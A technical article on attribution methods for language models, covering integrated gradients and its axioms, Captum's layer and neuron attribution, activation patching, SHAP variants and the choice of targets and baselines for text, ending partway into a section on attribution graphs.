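# Layer and neuron attribution for language models: integrated gradients, its variants and their limits

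## What input, layer and neuron attribution measure

Attribution methods divide a number computed by a neural network among the parts of the input, or the parts of the network, that produced it. The user chooses this number, called the target, which could be the score a language model gives to "Rome" as the next word of a sentence. Researchers use each part's share to debug wrong predictions, look for biases, and find where in a model a behaviour arises.

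Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per input feature, relative to a baseline input. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause are already comparing what happened with a case where the cause is absent, and the baseline represents that case. For an image, the baseline could be a black picture, and for text, it could be zeros in place of each word's vector.

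### One sentence through a transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". The prompt is short enough to follow through a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A real tokenizer may split "Colosseum" into several pieces, but suppose it stays whole, so that the text has four tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding. Each of the four positions then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the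 vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, a layer turns the vector x into a new one in two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

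Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. In the example, the model predicts the next word from the last position, which started as the embedding of "in" and contained nothing about a landmark, so some head has to bring that information over from "Colosseum".

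The MLP processes the vector x at each position separately. It multiplies x by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out. The outputs of g are the neuron activations n_1, n_2, …. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) rewrite the MLP's output as the sum n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + …, where w_u is row u of W_out. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

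*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can mean one dimension of any activation, but uses it for one dimension of the MLP activation just before the second matrix, the down projection. That is the meaning to assume by default. The definition matters in models such as Llama, whose MLPs compute this activation as a product, σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Only the first factor passes through the nonlinearity σ, but the neuron's activation is the whole product.

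Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single entry of the stream is special. Neurons inside the MLP can't be rotated this way because the function g acts on each one separately, which is a reason to score them rather than entries of the stream. Some researchers instead learn their units by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, which can be scored in place of a neuron.

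After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "in" by an unembedding matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Many experiments therefore use the difference between two logits as the target, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

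Because the final vector is a sum, the direct effect of a neuron at the last position on the "Rome" logit is easy to calculate. If we still ignore the rescaling, it equals the neuron's activation times the dot product of w_u with the unembedding vector for "Rome". This leaves out the neuron's effect through the inputs of later layers, which may be most of its effect if the neuron is in an early layer. Measuring this indirect effect takes a gradient or an intervention.

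### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of the target with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the target changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass computes the gradient for every embedding entry and every neuron, which makes it an appealing starting point. But the gradient measures local sensitivity, which can differ sharply from how much the number contributes to the target.

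For f(x) = min(2x, 1), moving from a baseline of x = 0 to an input of x = 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole increase. But the function has slope 2 until x = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, so the gradient at x = 1 is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, also gives 0. The function has saturated, so a small change to x = 1 doesn't affect the output, even though removing x would reduce it to 0.

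Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of the same shape, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue that plain gradients violate a minimal requirement. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.) The requirement is that if an input and a baseline differ only in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from baseline to input. For min(2x, 1), the slope is 2 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so the average is 1, which is the correct score.

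Saturation can occur in many parts of a language model. For example, an attention weight close to 0 or 1 lies on a flat stretch of the softmax. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared gradient-based estimates with measured effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many of the important units that the estimates ranked too low fed directly into attention weights, which suggests that saturation was the cause.

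### Captum's three questions

Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. Lin (2021), in *ELI5*, reports that it was released at the PyTorch Developer Conference in October 2019 and that Facebook used it to study how its models interpreted profiles and other pages. Captum's developers, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Captum* that existing attribution libraries gave too little support to PyTorch models that work with different kinds of data. The library is intended for model developers, interpretability researchers and engineers who run trained models in products. Two attribution libraries for language models, Ecco and inseq, build on it.

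Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts attribution methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores how much each input feature contributes to the model's output. Layer attribution scores how much each neuron in a chosen layer contributes to the output. Neuron attribution scores how much each input feature contributes to the activation of one hidden neuron. The names can be confusing because finding which neurons contribute to the output "Rome" requires layer attribution, not neuron attribution.

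A made-up, simplified version of the Colosseum prompt shows the difference. The signal from "Colosseum" has strength c and the signal from "in" has strength p. Both equal 1, and both have a baseline of 0. There are two neurons. Neuron A computes ReLU(2c + p) and supports "Rome". Neuron B computes ReLU(p) and pushes slightly toward "Paris" after any "in". The target, "Rome" minus "Paris", is 2A − B. With these inputs, A = 3, B = 1 and the target is 5. At the baseline, all three are 0.

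| Question | Captum's group | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does each input contribute to the output? | Primary | "Colosseum" 4, "in" 1 | 5 |
| How much does each hidden unit contribute to the output? | Layer | A 6, B −1 | 5 |
| How much does each input contribute to neuron A? | Neuron | "Colosseum" 2, "in" 1 | 3 |

The input "in" scores 1 because it adds 2 to the target through neuron A and subtracts 1 through neuron B. Only the scores of the hidden units show these opposing effects. Neither ReLU saturates in this small example, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and removing a part all give the same scores. In a real transformer, the three methods generally give different scores.

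Input attribution for a prompt takes an extra step because the table lookup that turns tokens into embeddings has no gradient. A gradient method therefore scores the entries of each embedding and combines them into one score per token. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, also score larger units by substituting other text and averaging the changes. Their prompt was "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, which it made more likely, and −0.88 for hiking, which it made less likely.

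Layer attribution produces far more scores than input attribution. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation, the scores have the same shape as the layer, so a four-token prompt and an MLP with 10,000 neurons yield 40,000 scores, one per neuron per position. For neuron attribution, the user first selects a neuron, for instance the one that scored highest in the layer. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation describes neuron integrated gradients as integrated gradients with that neuron's activation as the output. Neuron conductance, in the same group of methods, also accounts for the neuron's effect on the model's final output.

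Input and layer attribution scores add up to the same total when the method satisfies completeness, the rule that scores sum to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the package page for the Captum library, has an example with three inputs and three hidden neurons. Integrated gradients gives the inputs −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, a total of −3.15. Conductance, a layer method, gives −3.09 to the third neuron and zero to the others. The 0.06 difference between the totals is numerical error.

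According to the same page, a positive score means that the input raised the result, a negative score means that it lowered it, and a score of zero means that it contributed nothing. With plain gradients, which Captum also offers under the name saliency, a score of zero does not reliably mean that the input contributed nothing. In the min(2x, 1) example, x received a score of zero even though it was the only input.

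### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation directly tests what a part of the model does by replacing a token or an activation with a reference value, running the model again and measuring how the target changes. The reference value is zero in zero ablation and the part's average over a dataset in mean ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the model.

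Activations in the Colosseum prompt encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a neuron can damage any of this information. Activation patching can isolate one part, such as the landmark's identity, by taking the replacement value from a second prompt that differs only in that respect. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its value from the Louvre run. The later layers recompute, and the effect of the patch is the target's value with the patch minus its value without it.

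Suppose that, in the miniature, the Louvre prompt changes c to −1 and leaves p at 1. Neuron A becomes ReLU(−2 + 1) = 0, neuron B stays at 1, and the target is −1, which favours "Paris". Patching A's value into the Colosseum run moves the target from 5 to −1, an effect of −6. Patching B has no effect, because B has the same value on both prompts, but zero-ablating B raises the target from 5 to 6. Both results are correct, because B influences the output but does not help distinguish the two landmarks.

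Patching also works in the other direction. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the model needs the original activation to answer "Rome". Copying from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether the copied activation is enough to produce "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results.

These interventions are the standard check on attribution scores, and scores are faithful to the degree that they predict the interventions' results. But interventions can also mislead. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network equivalent to min(i₁ + i₂, 1) with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ablating one input at a time suggests that neither matters, although setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.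 Similarly, when an experimenter ablates certain attention heads in a real model, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Ferrando and colleagues add that ablating with zeros or random noise can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally operates.

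The larger obstacle is compute, because each intervention needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.6 million at each position. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them one by one would take a month, and experimenters usually want an average over many prompts. A gradient-based method can estimate all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

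Kramár and colleagues therefore rank the units by the quick estimate and patch only the highest-ranked. This catches units whose estimates are too high but misses those that wrongly score near zero, because they are never patched. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) still find that the estimates can be far from the measured effects, in work with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They also find that verifying every estimate takes as much compute as patching every unit.

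## Computing integrated gradients for an input

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient, taken along the straight line from baseline to input, by the distance that the feature moves. Write F for the target, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

α is the position on the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). In a language model, the features are the entries of the token embeddings.

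The integral has no usable closed form for an ordinary neural network, so software replaces it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use m equally spaced points, the last of which is the input itself:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

In order, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the target F, the baseline x′ and the number of steps m.
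2. Build the m points x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the model forward at each point and backpropagate from F to get the gradient for all features at once. The points don't depend on one another, so they can go through the model in batches.
4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by x_i − x′_i.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ too much, raise m and repeat.

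### A product of two inputs

The function F = x₁·x₂ is small enough to work through by hand. Take the input (2, 3), where F = 6, and the baseline (0, 0), where F = 0. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. At position α the line passes through (2α, 3α), so

IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3

IG₂ = 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3

The scores add up to 6, which is the change in F. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the input, (3, 2), so the two features score 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. The total of 12 is twice the output because the method credits each feature with the whole product.

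Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the split. F is still 0 there, so the scores still total 6, but the line now passes through (1 + α, 3α). As a result, x₁ scores 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 and x₂ scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function at the input (1, 1), where the baseline (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of zero because x₁ doesn't change along the line. They regard both splits as valid because each baseline defines a different comparison.

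### How many steps to take

With baseline (0, 0) and 10 steps, the sum samples 3α at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0. The average of these values is 1.65 instead of 1.5, so x₁ scores 3.3, and x₂ also scores 3.3. The total is too high by 0.6. More steps shrink the error:

| Steps | Score of each feature | Total | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
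| 100 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.02 |

Sarpong and Commey point out that with one step, the method is gradient times input. In the example, the error with m steps is 6/m, so doubling the steps halves it. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error of such sums by L‖x − x′‖²/(2m), where L is an upper limit on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. Here L is 1 and the squared distance is 4 + 9 = 13, so the bound for 10 steps is 0.65, slightly above the actual error of 0.6.

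Choosing the sample points better can greatly reduce how many are needed. The sum is too high because the gradient grows along the line and each sample comes from the far end of its interval. A single sample at the midpoint, α = 0.5, gives exactly 3 and 3. This is the simplest case of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses both the positions and the weights of its points. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property by building a graph network entirely from polynomial operations, so that a known number of points gives exact scores. A transformer has no such guarantee because its softmaxes aren't polynomials.

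Another option is to estimate the same integral with unevenly spaced points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates the error of each step as half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length, and its algorithm picks the points that minimize the total. This makes the steps short where the gradient changes quickly and long elsewhere.

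Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Some recent work on language models uses many more gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 reference embeddings, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 evaluations.

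Checking the total in step 6 catches most numerical errors, but it can miss errors that cancel across features. For example, for F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the correct scores are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, each off by 10 percent, but their total is still the correct value, 0.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by its mathematical properties rather than by experiments, because no empirical test they could think of could isolate errors in the attribution method. For example, if removing the top-scoring pixels fails to lower a model's output, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image that the removal created. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that has them. Below, A_i(F) is the score of feature i for target F, with x and x′ fixed.

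| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. | If x_j = x′_j for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(F) ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then A_i(F) = A_i(G) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output. | Σ A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
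| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their scores. | A_i(aF + bG) = a A_i(F) + b A_i(G) |
| Dummy | A feature that the function doesn't depend on scores zero. | If ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere, then A_i(F) = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. | If swapping x_i and x_j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(F) = A_j(F) |

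The proof of completeness is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the target's value at position α on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which equals F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of the IG_i.

Sensitivity follows from completeness. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, the others score zero, so that feature must account for the whole difference in output. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. Dummy holds because the gradient for a feature the model doesn't depend on is zero along the whole line. Symmetric features with equal baseline values and equal input values have equal gradients at every point on the line, so they get equal scores.

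Integrated gradients is implementation invariant, meaning it gives the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function, because the gradient depends only on the function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function in different ways. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation give the two networks different attributions. Invariance matters because two training runs could arrive at different weights for the same function.

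The completeness proof has a technical gap. Networks with ReLUs have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, and the 2017 paper required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that this condition isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function meets it and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that F is differentiable at almost every point on the line. F = max(x₁, x₂) fails this last requirement on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which runs entirely along the kink, so the scores are undefined.

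### The uniqueness dispute

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is essentially the only method with these properties. The argument starts from path methods, which replace the straight line with some other path γ(t) from baseline to input:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) × γ_i′(t) dt

Lerma and Lucas illustrate geometrically how the scores for x₁·x₂ depend on the path. Consider a path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) that never moves down or left. Within the rectangle that has those two points as opposite corners, the score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The scores always add up to the rectangle's area of 6, but different paths divide it differently. The diagonal gives each input 3, while raising x₁ to 2 before raising x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 6.

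Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues took the claim about path methods from economics, treating attribution as a cost-sharing problem. In such a problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, F is the total cost, and a rule divides that cost among them. In 1974, Aumann and Shapley described the rule that corresponds to integrated gradients, and in 2004 Friedman proved a theorem about which rules satisfy the axioms.

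Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's cost-sharing theorem doesn't apply to attribution. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. He also considered only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. A logit can fall when a feature rises, so attribution has to allow negative scores, and the axioms then don't rule out non-monotone paths.

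The counterexample again uses x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and back down to (1, 0). On the way across, x₂ is 1 and x₁ gains a score of 1. On the way down, x₁ is 1 and x₂ gets −1. The method satisfies all four axioms. But this function never decreases when a feature rises, so every monotone path, and any average of monotone paths, gives scores of zero or more. The negative score therefore shows that the method is not one the 2017 claim allows. The scores are also hard to defend, because x₂ has the same value at the baseline and the input.

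To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if F never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. They extend the result to ReLU networks under some conditions. To apply Friedman's theorem from cost sharing, they shift and flip the axes so that the baseline is zero, then add a linear function steep enough to make F non-decreasing. Linearity allows them to subtract the added part afterwards.

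Symmetry also isn't enough to establish that the straight line is unique. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, so a path may bend whenever they don't. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that does this. In the running example, their curve is (t² + t, t² + 2t), which ends at (2, 3) and gives scores of about 3.17 and 2.83. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line, which seems right. Sarpong and Commey's survey still lists the 2017 axioms as singling out the straight line, though it adds that such results fix the class of methods in advance.

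### Later characterizations

Stronger axioms do establish uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove it in four ways.

Integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, and this is the characterization closest to the original. Affine scale invariance means that scores don't change when a feature switches units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It requires every path to be a stretched copy of one basic path, which rules out paths that bend for some inputs and not for others.

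Another uniqueness argument uses proportionality. If F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (2, 3), the output of 125 splits into 50 and 75. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had made a similar claim without non-decreasing positivity in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that it had the same flaw as the 2017 argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more obvious sense for dividing a bill than for explaining a model.

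The third replaces it with symmetric monotonicity. Under this axiom, if F is never steeper in one feature than G is in another between baseline and input, the first feature's score per unit of movement can't exceed the second's. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this is enough for smooth functions.

The last characterization is based on how a method splits credit for products of powers. For x₁²·x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the output of 12 in proportion to the exponents, giving 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. Integrated gradients is the only method that splits all such products this way and whose scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's Taylor approximations. The Shapley value, described below, would give 6 to each input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the split by exponents, and give x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ as an example where equal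 credit looks naive. Even so, they doubt there is a single best attribution method.

### What the axioms do and do not justify

The axioms are good reasons to prefer integrated gradients to a plain gradient, which fails sensitivity, or to a method whose scores depend on how a network is implemented. They also make each score a share of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

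The axioms don't determine which baseline to use or whether the path should be straight. The same method gives splits of 3 and 3 or 1.5 and 4.5 with different baselines, and both splits satisfy the axioms. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed path, the path integral is the only way to divide credit that satisfies a set of natural axioms. The paper treats the choice of path as a modelling decision and learns paths from a generative model that gradually turns reference samples into realistic data. A straight line isn't based on the data in this way and can pass through points unlike anything the model saw in training.

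The axioms also don't connect a score to the effect of an intervention. In the example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, but the score of x₁ is 3. The score is correct, since 3 is x₁'s share of an effect that needs both features, but it is only half the effect of removing x₁, and computing the integral more precisely wouldn't change that. Whether scores predict the effects of interventions on a real model has to be tested empirically, and impossibility theorems limit what axioms can guarantee about it.

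### SHAP, expected gradients and gradient SHAP

Several related methods avoid committing to a single path or baseline by averaging over many. The oldest idea behind them is the Shapley value from game theory. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each one with the change it causes. Then average over all orders. With v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present and n for the number of features, the score is

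φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

For x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0), whichever feature comes second gets all 6, so the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each feature 3. Integrated gradients gives the same result here, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each feature a half. They call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

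SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, averages over these orders, and in many versions over data as well, because v(S) requires some way of making a feature absent. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three versions. Baseline Shapley gives absent features their baseline values, random-baseline Shapley averages over baselines drawn from a distribution, and the conditional version averages the model's output over examples that match the input on the features in S. The conditional version can violate the dummy axiom. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores x, but the input (5, 5) is a rare point in data where x is otherwise 1 and y is 1 or 2. Knowing that x = 5 reveals that y = 5, so x gets half the credit, a score of about 11.25. In a linear model of diabetes, they found that seven of the ten features were unused but still got nonzero scores. *Algorithms to estimate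 Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise finds that conditional values split credit between correlated features, even when one has a coefficient of zero. Such scores may be acceptable for measuring what a feature reveals about the prediction, but they are misleading about what the model does with its input. Exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions for neural networks use sampling or approximation.

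Expected gradients averages over baselines and over positions on the line, but not over orders. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it because a fixed baseline hides any feature that happens to match it. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels always score zero. They draw the baseline x′ from the training data and α uniformly between 0 and 1:

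EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))]

The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely baselines for the product example, the scores are 2.25 and 3.75, halfway between the two earlier answers. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, often by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. An average can also hide disagreement between baselines, so the result for each baseline is worth checking when there are only a few.

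Gradient SHAP averages over baselines and positions along the path, and Sarpong and Commey give it the same formula as expected gradients. They describe it as an estimate of Shapley values, but its scores don't always converge to them. For x₁²·x₂ with only the baseline (0, 0), more samples bring the scores closer to the 8 and 4 of integrated gradients than to the Shapley values of 6 and 6. Because Gradient SHAP samples positions at random, its scores can also be far off when it uses few samples. In the x₁·x₂ example, a single sample at α = 0.2 gives each feature 1.2, and one at α = 0.9 gives each 5.4, while the correct score is 3. Comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) minus the average baseline output helps show whether there were enough samples.

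## Choosing the target, baseline and steps for text

To run integrated gradients on a prompt, a user must choose the number to explain (the target), the text or vector to compare the prompt with (the baseline), the path between the baseline and the prompt, the number of steps, and a way to combine the scores of each token's embedding entries. Any of these choices can change which token ranks first.

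### Probability, logit or logit difference

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, "Rome", "Paris" and "the". As in the earlier Colosseum example, the signals c from "Colosseum" and p from "in" are both 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The logits are 2c + 2p for "Rome", 2p for "Paris" and 0 for "the". So "in" favours both cities equally, and only "Colosseum" distinguishes between them. Integrated gradients gives these scores:

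| Target | "Colosseum" | "in" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Log probability of "Rome" | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

With the logit as the target, the two words get equal attribution. A single logit also has no absolute scale, so a token that raised every logit by 5 would score 5 without changing any probability. The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" cancels any effect that is the same for both, so "in" gets no credit. The log probability compares "Rome" with every other word, so "in" gets some credit for making "Rome" more likely than "the".

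The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so at any single point the two targets rank the tokens identically. But integrated gradients averages over many points, and the probability target gives more weight to points where the word already has a high probability. Both gradients shrink toward zero as the probability approaches 1. The logit difference avoids this source of saturation because it is computed before the final softmax.

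In Captum, the gradient-based class for language models accepts only log probabilities. It can still be used to attribute a logit difference, because log P("Rome") − log P("Paris") equals the difference between the two logits. Since the method is linear, a user can run it once for each word, with the same baseline and steps, and subtract the scores. In the example, the scores for the log probability of "Paris" are −1.28 and 0.24, and subtracting them from the scores for "Rome" gives 2 and 0.

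### Contrastive targets on real failures

In contrastive attribution, the target is the logit of the token a model chose minus the logit of an alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. It computes the scores with AttnLRP, which propagates shares of the output backward through the network in one pass, so the results are evidence about the target but not about integrated gradients.

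For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two of the models agreed on. They then looked for a contrast token that would put the answer back on a correct course if it replaced the wrong token. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

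Most failures didn't yield such a pair. The usable share was 40.7 percent on MATH, 20.8 percent on IFEval (following instructions), 19.6 percent on EvalPlus (coding) and 17.0 percent on GAIA2 (agent tasks with prompts averaging about 12,000 tokens). On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that no contrast token met the condition. Contrastive attribution doesn't suit many errors because they can't be traced to a single word.

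Where a pair existed, the input scores alone usually revealed a pattern on every benchmark except MATH. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. For example, a prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but in the smallest model it didn't. Many of the MATH failures stayed unexplained, since scores for the prompt's tokens reveal little about how a model gets a digit wrong. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit.

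These judgments were partly subjective. Before discussing the categories, two annotators agreed on whether the scores explained the failure in 47 to 71 percent of cases. They later reached 88 percent agreement on a set of coding failures. In a more objective check on 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 top-scoring tokens made the model stop predicting the wrong token in every case, though it didn't necessarily predict the right one instead.

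The choice of contrast token matters somewhat. Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs for each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

### Answers longer than one token

The log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Captum explains each output token separately and adds up the scores. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum. In the prompt about Dave that Miglani and colleagues used, the positive score of "Palm Coast" for golfing and its negative scores for hiking and cooking add up to only −0.07, which makes the city seem to hardly matter. It's safer to look at the scores for individual output tokens before summing them.

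To explain the third output token, Captum appends the first two to both the prompt and the baseline. The scores therefore measure the prompt's direct effect on that token, with the earlier output held fixed. If a model writes out 5 + 3 = 8 and then "The answer is 8", the final 8 may depend mostly on the model's own working. The numbers in the question could then score close to zero, even though the working came from them.

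Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It builds a graph in which each piece of generated text receives influence from the prompt and from everything generated before it:

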